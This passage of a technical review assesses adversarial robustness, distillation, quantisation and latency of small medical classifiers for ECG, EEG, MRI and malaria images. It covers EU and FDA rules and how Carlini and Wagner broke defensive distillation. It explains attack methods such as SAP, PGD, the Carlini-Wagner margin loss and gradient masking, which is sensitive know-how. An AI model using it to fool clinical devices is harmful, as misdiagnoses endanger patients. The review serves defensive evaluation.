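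The target was a 13-layer network from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to sort single-lead ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. SAP changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly. Clinicians judged that 98.6% of 250 altered ECGs showed the same class as the original. They could pick out the altered trace only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

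*ECGadv* (2019) describes another attack that measures a perturbation's smoothness, not just its size. In a small test with 12 original ECGs, cardiologists gave every altered version the same label as its original.

PGD still matters for wearables because software classifies most traces from a watch before anyone looks at them. Smoothing is also a form of averaging, so a smoothed perturbation never exceeds the budget of the raw one, and PGD could in principle find every SAP example. A model that resisted every perturbation within the budget would therefore resist SAP, but a model that resists SAP may still fail under PGD.

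### A heartbeat classifier with 4,756 parameters

Wong, Nerbonne and Zhang (2023), in *Ultra-Efficient Edge Cardiac Disease Detection Towards Real-Time Precision Health*, distilled a 15-layer teacher with 214,277 parameters into a 15-layer student with 4,756 (4,765 in one passage of the paper). Both networks classify single heartbeats as normal, unknown or one of three abnormal types. The loss has the same form as ARD's.

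Wong and colleagues say the student has half the teacher's channels and a quarter as many neurons in its final layers. That would cut the number of parameters by a factor of 16 at most, not 45, so the student must be smaller than the paper describes.

Under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.03, the student had an accuracy of 96.0% but an average recall (balanced accuracy) of only 71.6%. Average recall is the better guide here because most heartbeats are normal. The student did badly on the unknown class, which has the fewest beats. Its recall on the other four classes averaged at most 89.5%, and would be that high only if it missed every unknown beat.

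The choice of data probably made the task easier. Wong and colleagues used 23 of the 48 half-hour recordings in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard public collection. They left out noisy recordings and others with rare but clinically significant rhythms.

The same patients very likely appear in both the training and the test data. The team cut the recordings into single beats and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, but did not report separating the beats by patient. A half-hour recording contains roughly 2,000 beats, so a random split would put beats from nearly every patient in all three sets. Beats from one person tend to look alike, which makes this test much easier than classifying the beats of a new patient, as a monitor has to do.

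It is also unclear whether the teacher helped. The teacher appears to have trained only on clean beats, so it was probably not robust. Under attack, the student is compared with one distilled without adversarial examples, which did much worse. There is no comparison with the same small network trained on adversarial examples without a teacher. Goldblum and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, this simpler method gave more robustness than ARD with a non-robust teacher.

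The test used one attack at one budget, and the paper doesn't give the number of attack steps, so the attack may have been weak. Wong and colleagues expect the student to fit easily on a small processor, but they did not run it on one.

### A teacher and student of the same size

Shao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, used the PhysioNet data and the same 13-layer architecture as Han's team. (This is not the Shao group that matched input gradients.) Their method, Adversarial Distillation Training (ADT), trains one network on an equal mix of clean ECGs and SAP examples. A second network with the same architecture then trains from scratch on both kinds of ECG, using soft labels from the first.

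They attacked each defence in two ways. One used adversarial examples made on an undefended network, and the other used examples made on the defended network itself.

| Training | SAP, made on undefended network | SAP, made on tested network | PGD, made on tested network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.6% | 42.6% | 39.1% |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
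| ADT, adversarial examples for first network only | 85.3% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ADT, adversarial examples for second network only | 85.8% | 81.5% | 79.8% |
| ADT, adversarial examples for both | 86.3% | 82.7% | 81.2% |

Defensive distillation, which uses no adversarial examples, does well in the first column and poorly in the second. Another defence, which penalises large input gradients, scores 76.8% in the first and 42.2% in the second, where it is no better than no defence. The first test mostly measures whether one network's weaknesses carry over to another, so it is little use for judging how well a defence works against an attacker who has a copy of the device's model.

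ADT beats adversarial training by 2.3 points when the attack targets the tested network. Shao and colleagues trained each network five times, and the standard deviations were below 0.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Judging by the drops they report, both methods had a clean accuracy of about 86.5%, the same as the undefended network. ADT takes about twice as long to train because it trains two networks.

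The best temperature was 1, so ADT's gain does not depend on the high temperatures that defensive distillation normally uses.

In partial versions of ADT, only one of the two networks trained on adversarial examples. When it was the second, that network learned from a non-robust teacher, much like Wong's student. It still beat adversarial training by 1.1 points, which the CIFAR-10 students with non-robust teachers did not, so Wong's teacher may have helped after all. When only the first network trained on adversarial examples, the second kept 76.6% accuracy, which suggests that distillation on clean ECGs can transfer a good deal of robustness at this budget.

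The test data has a flaw here too. To balance the classes, Shao's team copied the noise recordings five times and doubled the atrial fibrillation recordings before splitting the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing. Copied recordings make up nearly 30% of the enlarged set. If the split was random, each doubled recording in the test set had about a 90% chance of having its copy in the training set, and almost every noise recording in the test set had an identical copy there. This probably raises every score in the table, though it affects all the methods.

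Shao and colleagues also ran a black-box boundary attack, which starts from an ECG of the wrong class and moves it towards the original while the network keeps giving the wrong answer. All the defences scored between 88% and 92%, but only on examples generated against undefended networks. The team did not run the attack on the defended networks because every example it produces fools its target by design. They could instead have measured how large the perturbations had to be to fool those networks.

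### Larger perturbations

A budget of 10 is small. The PhysioNet recordings appear to use units of a thousandth of a millivolt, so 10 units is about 1% of the height of a typical heartbeat's main spike. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, attacked ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, with larger SAP budgets on the same dataset:

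| SAP budget | Ordinary ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 68.9% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 59.2% |
| 75 | 1.4% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 17.2% |

The adversarially trained ensemble scores about the same as Shao's adversarially trained network at 10, but its score drops another 20 points by 50. ADT's score could fall just as steeply.

Shao and colleagues tested PGD budgets from 5 to 25 and found that accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. But their attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it could move a value by at most 20. Accuracy may have levelled off because the attack could not use its whole budget, rather than because the network was robust. Their SAP attack may also have been weak. It cut an undefended network's accuracy by about half, while Han's attack made the same architecture misclassify 74% of the ECGs that it had previously classified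 correctly.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy much more on a harder task, classifying 12-lead ECGs into nine classes, where the ensemble's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 58.4%. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that the networks were too small for the larger input, a problem that distillation is supposed to ease. Nobody seems to have tested adversarial distillation on these recordings. The ensemble's robust scores need checking, because they are identical to two decimal places under PGD and SAP at each of the four budgets.

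### ECG defences without distillation

Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared several defences on PTB-XL, a large public ECG collection. Each cell gives the F1 score:

| Defence | Clean | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Smoothing the ECG first | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense, a denoising method | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

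Smoothing the ECG hardly helps because SAP's perturbations are already smooth. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each ECG and combines the answers, which makes it slow. CPR, the paper's own method, needs only one pass through the network. It encodes the waves of the heartbeat separately from the rest of the signal, so that the diagnosis depends mainly on the waves. But its mathematical guarantee covers only perturbations outside the waves, and an attacker can alter the waves too.

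Adversarial training leads by eight points, with almost no loss of performance on clean ECGs. It has an advantage in this test because the network trained on the same kind of attack. Jia and Liao consider it prohibitively compute-intensive, but the extra computation is needed only during training.

They also tested their models on ECGs from another collection, Chapman-Shaoxing. The undefended network's F1 score fell to 0.546 without any attack, almost as low as its score under SAP on PTB-XL. The CPR defence did no better on the clean ECGs, at 0.541. For a hospital, a change of data source could therefore do as much harm as an attack.

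An early-exit ensemble gets several opinions from one network. It adds small classifiers after some of the inner layers and averages their answers with the final one. Qendro and Mascolo, in *Towards Adversarial Robustness with Early Exit Ensembles*, tested this on ECGs and on recordings of brain activity, known as electroencephalograms (EEGs). The scores are F1, and the all-exits attack is the strongest of the three PGD variants they tried:

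| Defence | ECG: clean / PGD / all-exits attack | EEG: clean / PGD / all-exits attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 / 0.33 / – | 0.81 / 0.18 / – |
| Adversarial training | 0.92 / 0.73 / – | 0.80 / 0.82 / – |
| Early exits | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.81 / 0.48 |
| Early exits and adversarial training | 0.92 / – / 0.94 | 0.83 / – / 0.82 |

Early exits seem to match adversarial training under plain PGD, but plain PGD attacks only the final answer. The scores drop sharply when the attack targets every exit, so early exits work better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement. They increased computation by at most 12% and memory by at most 16%, and a distilled student could use them too.

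These results are not very reliable, however. The ECGs all came from one patient. Two of the adversarially trained models scored higher under attack than on clean signals, which suggests that the attacks were too weak. The stated attack budgets, 10 millivolts for ECGs and 100 for EEGs, can't be right, because a heartbeat's main spike is usually about 1 millivolt high and brain signals at the scalp are far smaller.

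Wiedeman and Wang instead tried to make the ensemble flag its own mistakes. They fed different frequency bands to different networks and penalised the networks for learning similar features. Accuracy still fell to 3.9% under SAP with a budget of 50. But averaged over all warning thresholds, the ensemble marked 67% of its wrong answers as uncertain, compared with 17% for an ordinary ensemble and 23% for an adversarially trained one. A monitor could send those cases to a clinician. A harder test would be an attacker who knew about the warning and searched for perturbations that make the networks agree on the wrong answer. Running several networks also offsets some of the savings from making each one small.

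### EEG and motion sensors

Brain–computer interfaces turn EEG signals into commands, for example to let a paralysed person spell words. These signals vary a lot between people and between days. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, reduced this variation before adversarial training. For each session, they computed the average covariance matrix $\bar{R}$ of the electrode signals, which describes how strongly the electrodes vary together, and transformed each recording $X$:

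$$\tilde{X} = \bar{R}^{-1/2} X$$

After this step, every session has the same average covariance. The smallest network they tested, EEGNet, has 1,676 parameters, about a third as many as Wong's student. The table shows its balanced accuracy at identifying which of four movements a person was imagining. The networks were trained on one day's session and tested on another's. AutoAttack's budget was 3% of the signal's standard deviation, and the training budgets are in the same units.

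| EEGNet training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial, budget 1% | 56.0% | 33.7% |
| Alignment only | 69.8% | 34.5% |
| Alignment and adversarial, budget 1% | 73.3% | 51.1% |
| Alignment and adversarial, budget 3% | 70.7% | 58.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about five points without alignment, but raised both scores at either budget when combined with it. Alignment alone is not a dependable defence, since it lowered EEGNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 4.4% to 0.5% on a six-movement dataset.

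A larger network, DeepCNN (94,079 parameters), was not more robust, scoring 65.0% on clean signals and 44.6% under AutoAttack after alignment and adversarial training with the 3% budget. A large EEG teacher may therefore help a student model less than a large image teacher would, though no published study seems to have tested adversarial distillation on EEG.

Chen and colleagues attacked the signals after alignment, but a real attacker might have to alter the raw signal, which would also change the alignment. For the robustness tests, they computed the alignment from a whole session, but a live device has to update it as each recording arrives. They tested the updating version only on unattacked signals, where it still improved accuracy.

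*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports much higher EEG scores, but they are not believable as measures of robustness. Chowdhury and Hossain turned EEG signals into pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their small network had 88.2% accuracy on clean pictures and averaged 99.97% under FGSM. At the largest budget, 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture the same uniform grey, leaving any classifier to guess among four classes, yet the network scored 99.94%. FGSM uses the true label to choose its changes, so if the network trained on such examples, it may have learned to read the label from the perturbation. Chowdhury and Hossain describe PGD but give no results for it.

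They also cite an attack called SAGA that lowered accuracy by 77% on average by altering only 5% of the EEG data, at a few electrodes and moments. A defence trained against small changes across the whole signal may not resist larger changes in a few places, which could be easier to make if an attacker controls one electrode.

For motion sensors, *WearGuard* (2025) uses several teachers to train a small autoencoder, a network that estimates the clean signal and passes it to the activity classifier. It recovers over 85% of clean accuracy under four attacks, so a classifier with 95% clean accuracy would keep about 81% or more. This could protect a classifier already on a device without retraining it. But CardioDefense's poor score under SAP suggests that this kind of defence may be unreliable, and an attacker with a copy of the device's software could run PGD through the autoencoder and classifier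 together.

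## Speed, memory and numerical precision on clinical hardware

A small student model is not always fast, because speed also depends on the hardware. Each clinical task has its own deadline. Manufacturers often store a model's numbers at lower precision so that it fits on a device, and this can change how the model behaves under adversarial attacks.

### How much time each task allows

A model works in real time if it finishes before someone needs the answer. For a continuous signal, it has to finish with one input before the next arrives:

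| Input | Time available |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat at 75 beats per minute | 800 ms |
| Heartbeat at 180 beats per minute | 333 ms |
| Endoscopy or ultrasound frame at 30 frames per second | 33 ms |
| Endoscopy or ultrasound frame at 60 frames per second | 17 ms |

The time limit for analyzing an emergency scan depends on how soon the doctors must act, not on a frame rate. If a stroke team wants a result within two minutes of the scan ending, and sending and preparing the images takes one minute, the model has 60 seconds to process the whole scan.

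An endoscopy system has to decode and resize each frame, run the model and draw the result, all within the 33 ms available per frame. It has to meet this limit for nearly every frame, because if 1% run late, the display stutters about every three seconds, even if the average latency is acceptable.

The model's speed hardly matters for long ECG recordings, because a classifier that needs 30 seconds of signal can't give its first answer until that signal has been recorded, even if it runs in a millisecond.

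### Why a smaller model may not be much faster

In *From Performance to Practice*, Lan, Choi and colleagues (2026) distilled a network that outlines brain regions on MRI scans. Each layer of the student networks had half or a quarter as many channels as the teacher's.

| | Teacher | Half width | Quarter width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 102.4 million | 25.6 million | 6.4 million |
| Operations | 3,365 billion | 853 billion | 219 billion |
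| Memory | 14.0 GB | 9.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Time on a server CPU | 82.7 s | 45.8 s | 27.2 s |
| Time on an RTX 2080 Ti (consumer GPU) | 2.07 s | 1.45 s | 1.16 s |
| Time on an H100 (data-centre GPU) | 1.02 s | 0.67 s | 0.53 s |

The quarter-width student has 94% fewer parameters and does 93% fewer operations than the teacher, but its latency is only 67% lower on the CPU, 44% lower on the 2080 Ti and 48% lower on the H100. Under the 60-second limit above, a hospital with only a CPU could use either student but not the teacher, while a hospital with either GPU could use any of the three models.

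Memory traffic probably explains much of the difference. In a layer with $C$ input and $C$ output channels, the arithmetic grows with $C^2$, but the image data that the processor reads and writes grows only with $C$. A student with a quarter of the teacher's channels therefore does a sixteenth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data. If the processor spends most of its time waiting for data, the student can be at most about four times as fast as the teacher.

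The CPU times fit this explanation well. With $w$ as the width relative to the teacher, a straight line through the first two times is

$$\text{time} \approx 9 + 74w \ \text{seconds}$$

This predicts 27.4 seconds for the quarter-width student, and Lan and colleagues measured 27.2. The same calculation for the 2080 Ti gives a fixed overhead of about 0.8 seconds, so even a tiny student would take about 40% of the teacher's time on that card. But there are only three data points, and the paper doesn't break down the running time.

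The type of network also affects speed. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan and colleagues timed two malaria classifiers on a four-core CPU, MobileNetV3 (a successor to MobileNetV2) and Swin-Tiny (a vision transformer with about 29 million parameters). Swin-Tiny does 77 times as many multiply-and-add operations but took only nine times as long per image, about 103 ms compared with 11 ms. MobileNets save arithmetic by splitting each convolution into two simpler steps, but the processor still has to move a lot of data for each calculation.

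Hasan and colleagues consider Swin-Tiny's 103 ms per image fast enough for screening single images. However, each image shows one blood cell, and a diagnosis may require many cells. Swin-Tiny would take 103 seconds to process 1,000 cells, and MobileNetV3 would take 11 seconds. For video at 60 frames per second, MobileNetV3 would leave about 6 ms per frame for other processing, while Swin-Tiny would be too slow even for 30 frames per second.

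Published speeds can also depend on batch size, the number of inputs a processor handles together. Suppose a GPU processes 32 frames in 64 ms, an average of 2 ms per frame. At 30 frames per second, the device would still spend about a second collecting the batch. A bedside device usually has to process each input as it arrives, so manufacturers should measure latency with a batch size of one, on the hardware they plan to sell.

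### Medical distillation without adversarial training

Lan and colleagues tested their students on 101 MRI scans with manually corrected labels. The quarter-width student had a Dice score of 80.6, compared with 81.7 for the teacher and 78.9 for the same small network trained without a teacher. Distillation therefore recovered 1.7 points of the gap between the small network and the teacher. It had no effect on latency, because the device doesn't run the teacher.

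On abdominal CT scans, distillation raised the quarter-width student's average score over 13 organs and other structures from 80.4 to 82.8, but its score for the left kidney fell from 93.3 to 85.5. The test set had only six patients, so one bad scan could have caused much of this fall. Lan and colleagues didn't test any of the models against adversarial attacks.

*Knowledge Distillation from Medical Vision Foundation Models to Lightweight Networks* compares two teachers for small classifiers of skin and retinal images. The first, RETFound, is a foundation model, a large pretrained network that can be adapted to many tasks. It has 307 million parameters and was trained on retinal images. The second, ConvNeXt-Base, has 89 million and was trained on ordinary photographs. The smaller student, MobileNetV3-Small, has 2.5 million.

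ConvNeXt was the better teacher for both students on both tasks, including the retinal one. On skin images, MobileNetV3-Small reached a balanced accuracy of 82.6% with ConvNeXt as its teacher and 76.3% with RETFound. Some students of RETFound did worse than the same network trained without a teacher. The paper concludes that a teacher's accuracy after fine-tuning matters more than medical pretraining. But it compared only two teachers, and ConvNeXt may have been easier to imitate because it is a convolutional network like its students, while RETFound is a transformer.

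### How 8-bit quantisation works

Networks normally store each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantisation replaces these numbers with less precise ones, usually 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, which take a quarter of the memory. A scale $S$ and an offset $Z$ convert each value $x$ to an integer $q$:

$$q = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{S}\right) + Z,\ -128,\ 127\right), \qquad S = \frac{x_{max} - x_{min}}{255}$$

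If the values in a layer run from −1.00 to 1.55, then $S$ is 0.01 and $Z$ is −28. A value of 0.503 becomes 50 − 28 = 22, which the device later converts back to 0.01 × (22 + 28) = 0.50, with a rounding error of 0.003.

Quantisation usually changes accuracy little. In the comparison of RETFound and ConvNeXt, it changed accuracy by at most 0.3% and reduced MobileNetV3-Small to 4.2 MB. Kansal, Khullar and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Lightweight Medical AI for Chest CT Classification*, combined distillation with quantisation and cut memory use from about 2,465 MB to 618 MB. Quantisation alone gives a fourfold reduction, which is almost exactly what they measured, so distillation seems to have saved no memory. Their DenseNet121 student had 91.4% validation accuracy, compared with 77.2% for its badly overfitted teacher.

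Making a model smaller doesn't always make it faster. Hasan and colleagues quantised Swin-Tiny after training, which reduced it from 110.1 MB to 27.9 MB, but its latency only fell from 104.2 ms to 103.5 ms. The speedup may be larger on devices with circuits built for 8-bit arithmetic, which the study did not test.

Their method also quantised only the linear layers, in which every input connects to every output. MobileNetV3 consists mostly of convolutions, so its file stayed at 6.21 MB. The model they call "MobileNet INT8" is therefore almost the same as the 32-bit version.

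Their memory figures are not reliable either. They report that Swin-Tiny's working memory peaks at 0.01 MB, but a single 224-by-224 colour image takes 0.6 MB in 32-bit form. The tool they used, tracemalloc, tracks memory that Python allocates and probably missed the network's own data. A manufacturer couldn't use this figure to decide whether the model fits on a device.

### How quantisation can change robustness

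Rounding slightly changes the output of every layer. A robust student may classify many attacked images correctly by only a small margin, so rounding could cause it to misclassify some of them. Rounding doesn't remove the attack, because an attack can change a pixel by several brightness steps.

Quantisation can also make a model look more robust than it is. The rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who uses its exact gradient cannot tell how to change the input. This is a form of gradient masking.

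Hasan and colleagues found that 8-bit quantisation did not protect Swin-Tiny from 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), which reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. They had initially expected quantisation to protect the model, and under FGSM the 8-bit version did keep 68% accuracy, compared with only 15% for the 32-bit version. PGD also reduced MobileNetV3 and another small transformer, ViT-Tiny, to 0.00%.

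Hasan and colleagues attribute the good FGSM score to gradient masking, but this doesn't fit their published procedure. It says they computed the FGSM and PGD perturbations on the 32-bit model and then tested the same altered images on both versions. If they followed it, rounding couldn't have hidden any gradients from the attacker, and the 53-point gap under FGSM needs another explanation. The PGD result would also be more worrying, because an attacker with the original 32-bit model could defeat the 8-bit one without any gradients from the device.

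A separate black-box test attacked Swin-Tiny with adversarial examples made on MobileNetV3. Even with a budget of 0.1, the 8-bit version kept 81% accuracy and the 32-bit version 82%. This is weak evidence of safety, because the two networks have very different architectures. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attacks, made on a copy with the target's architecture, did much more damage. The malaria attack scores are all whole percentages, which suggests the test may have used only about 100 images.

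None of these malaria models was adversarially trained, so the study doesn't show how much robustness a distilled student would lose when quantised. A manufacturer could check this by making adversarial examples on the 32-bit student and running them on the 8-bit version. It should also run the gradient-free Square Attack directly on the 8-bit version.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained network that seem to contribute little. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole channels. An ordinary processor still multiplies by the zeros, so unstructured pruning saves time only with software or hardware that can skip them. Structured pruning makes the layer smaller, so any processor has fewer multiplications to do.

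Hasan and colleagues cite CerebroNet, a brain MRI classifier that combines distillation with unstructured pruning. It is up to 17 times smaller, with 637,000 parameters, and reportedly has over 96% accuracy on clean images.

Pruning could harm a robust student because a weight that barely affects predictions on clean images may still matter under attack. Retraining often follows pruning, and if a manufacturer retrains the student on clean images and true labels, its clean accuracy may recover while its robustness disappears, much as true labels weakened Goldblum and colleagues' clean-image students. Retraining with the adversarial distillation loss should reduce this risk. The same applies to retraining after quantisation.

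### Many robust students from one training run

A manufacturer might need one student for a watch, another for a bedside monitor and a larger one for a hospital computer. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) train students of many sizes together inside one large network. Each student uses a subset of the large network's layers and channels and shares its weights. Their ResNet version contains about $2 \times 10^{19}$ possible students.

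The method works as follows:

1. Train the largest network with TRADES for 300 passes through the data. It becomes the teacher.
2. For 120 passes, pick students of varying width and train them with RSLAD's loss. Because the weights are shared, each update also changes the large network.
3. For another 120 passes, vary the number of layers as well.
4. For a final 120 passes, also vary the number of channels inside each block.
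5. Measure the clean and robust accuracy of 2,000 students, and train a small network to predict both scores from a student's design.
6. Use an evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes and recombines the best designs, to find a student with high predicted scores and a limited number of operations.

When Mousavi and colleagues picked students of all sizes at random from the start instead of following the gradual order, the best robust accuracy was 14 points lower for the ResNet version and 5 points for the MobileNet version.

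They tested the selected students on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, but not with AutoAttack:

| Student and training | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, TRADES | 4.2 million | 80.0% | 48.6% |
| MobileNetV3, RSLAD | 4.2 million | 81.2% | 50.5% |
| MobileNetV3, ProARD | 5.3 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50, TRADES | 23.5 million | 84.7% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50, RSLAD | 23.5 million | 86.0% | 52.6% |
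| ResNet-50, ProARD | 24.9 million | 87.0% | 54.2% |

For MobileNetV3, ProARD is about as good as training one student with RSLAD, but its student has 25% more parameters. ProARD's main benefit is that it needs less computation to serve many devices. Mousavi and colleagues report a 60-fold saving in GPU time for 50 devices, which seems too high. It would mean that ProARD uses less GPU time than one of the 50 separate runs, although it makes 660 passes through the data. The comparison may include training a new WideResNet teacher for every device, when one teacher could serve them all.

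The search also limits the number of operations instead of latency. Mousavi and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the hardware, but it predicts speed poorly, as the MRI and malaria timings show. A manufacturer could time a sample of students on the actual device and use those times in the search. The manufacturer should then attack several of the best candidates directly, because the predictor's typical error of about 0.7 points is larger than some of the differences in the table.

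### Defences that add work to each prediction

Like Jia and Liao, Hasan and colleagues object to the amount of computation adversarial training needs, but a manufacturer can do the training on a server before installing the student. Once installed, an adversarially distilled student takes exactly as long to run as an ordinary network with the same architecture.

Other defences do extra work on every input. The table below applies them to the 11 ms malaria classifier, assuming that the CPU runs one network after another:

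| Defence | Network runs per image | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially distilled student | 1 | 11 ms |
| Purifier as slow as the classifier | 2 | 22 ms |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 55 ms |
| Randomised smoothing with 100 noisy copies | 100 | 1.1 s |

A purifier is a network designed to remove the perturbation before classification, like WearGuard's autoencoder for motion sensors. The purifier in the table would miss the 17 ms limit for video but easily meet the limit for a heartbeat. Some purifiers clean an image in many rounds, and each round adds time. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of each image, which Hasan and colleagues estimate would take about 10 seconds per image with Swin-Tiny. A GPU could process the copies together and reduce the delay, but a small device may not have one.

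The student is certainly faster than its teacher, but its robustness on medical data is uncertain, and medical studies tend to measure either speed or robustness, not both. Xiao and colleagues used AutoAttack but did not report latency. Hasan and colleagues measured latency but used PGD on undefended models, and Lan and colleagues measured latency without any attacks. It is unclear whether anyone has measured latency and AutoAttack accuracy on the same medical model. All the medical examples here come from research experiments, so it is also unclear whether any device in clinical use contains an adversarially distilled student.

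### What regulators ask for

The US FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers threat modelling, security testing and the security information that manufacturers should submit before selling a device with software. Its recommendations aren't binding, but a separate law, Section 524B, sets security requirements for certain "cyber devices".

According to the security firm Blue Goat Cyber, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists evasion among the AI risks that cybersecurity threats can affect. Evasion means using adversarial examples to make a model give the wrong answer. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also includes model evasion among the risks that FDA guidance links to cybersecurity.

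*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. Manufacturers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so it doesn't require adversarial training or distillation.

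These duties will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, the date the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Team-NB, an association of organisations that certify medical devices, confirms that this date covers medical devices. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately. Systems already on the market by August 2028 generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

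The details could still change. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices and rely mainly on the existing device rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Technical standards are also late. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

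## Whether distilled robustness survives stronger attacks

Robust accuracy measures a model's resistance only to the attack used in the test, and researchers have overestimated the robustness of distilled models before. In 2015, a method called defensive distillation seemed to stop more than 99% of attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits. Within a year, a slightly different attack fooled the classifier on 96% of images. Adversarial distillation works differently and has passed much harder tests, though few of those tests used medical data.

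### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The teacher and student have the same architecture, so the method doesn't make the model smaller. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 40, in its softmax function.
2. Run the training images through it at the same temperature and save the soft labels.
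3. Train a second network on those soft labels, also at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Neither network trains on adversarial examples. Papernot's team tested the result with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, up to 112 per image, to make the network choose a particular wrong class. They attacked 100 images from each dataset, once for each of the nine wrong classes:

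| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 47.6% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.1% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. Papernot's team proposed that a high temperature makes the network's outputs less sensitive to each pixel, and that the trained weights keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returns to 1. They called this explanation an intuition that needed further analysis.

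Two details in the paper now look like warnings. It notes that a second network that perfectly matched the first would give the same outputs, so any extra robustness had to come from imperfect training. Distillation also shrank the gradients an attacker would use by factors of up to $10^{30}$. The paper presents this as lower sensitivity, but a real change in sensitivity is unlikely to be that large.

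### How the gradient disappears

Suppose a network trained at temperature 40 has two classes and gives the right one a probability of 98.2%. The softmax needs a gap of 4 between the two scaled outputs to produce that probability. Since the scaled outputs are the raw outputs divided by 40, the raw gap is 160. At temperature 1, the softmax uses the raw gap directly:

| | Softmax at temperature 40 | Softmax at temperature 1 |
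|---|---|---|
| Gap between the outputs | 4 | 160 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 1.8% | about $3 \times 10^{-70}$ |
| Value stored in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.018 | 0 |
| Gradient available to the attacker | Usable | Exactly 0 |

The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the wrong class's probability to zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero for every pixel. FGSM and PGD move each pixel by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the pixels stay where they are.

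The adversarial example still exists. If a small perturbation changes the scaled gap from 4 to −0.5, the raw gap changes from 160 to −20, and the network misclassifies the input at either temperature. Vaishnavi and colleagues attributed the misleading scores of their high-temperature students to the same gradient masking.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the total size of a network's raw outputs on MNIST averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at temperature 100.

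Carlini and Wagner then repaired the attack. They divided the raw outputs by the training temperature before the softmax, which restores the gradient, and used a simpler rule to choose which pixel to change next. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45. Defensive distillation clearly added no protection, although the comparison slightly favours the ordinary network because they had tuned the attack for distilled ones.

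Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids the softmax entirely. To make a network choose a target class $t$, the attack lowers

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

where the $z_i$ are the raw outputs. This is the target's distance behind the leading class, and its gradient doesn't vanish however large the gap is. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must be before the attack stops.

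Attacks built on this loss succeeded against defensively distilled networks on 100% of the images, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distilled CIFAR-10 network needed somewhat larger perturbations than the ordinary network. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.023, compared with 0.013 for the ordinary network, but both are below the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). On MNIST, the training temperature was almost uncorrelated with the size of the perturbation needed (−0.05).

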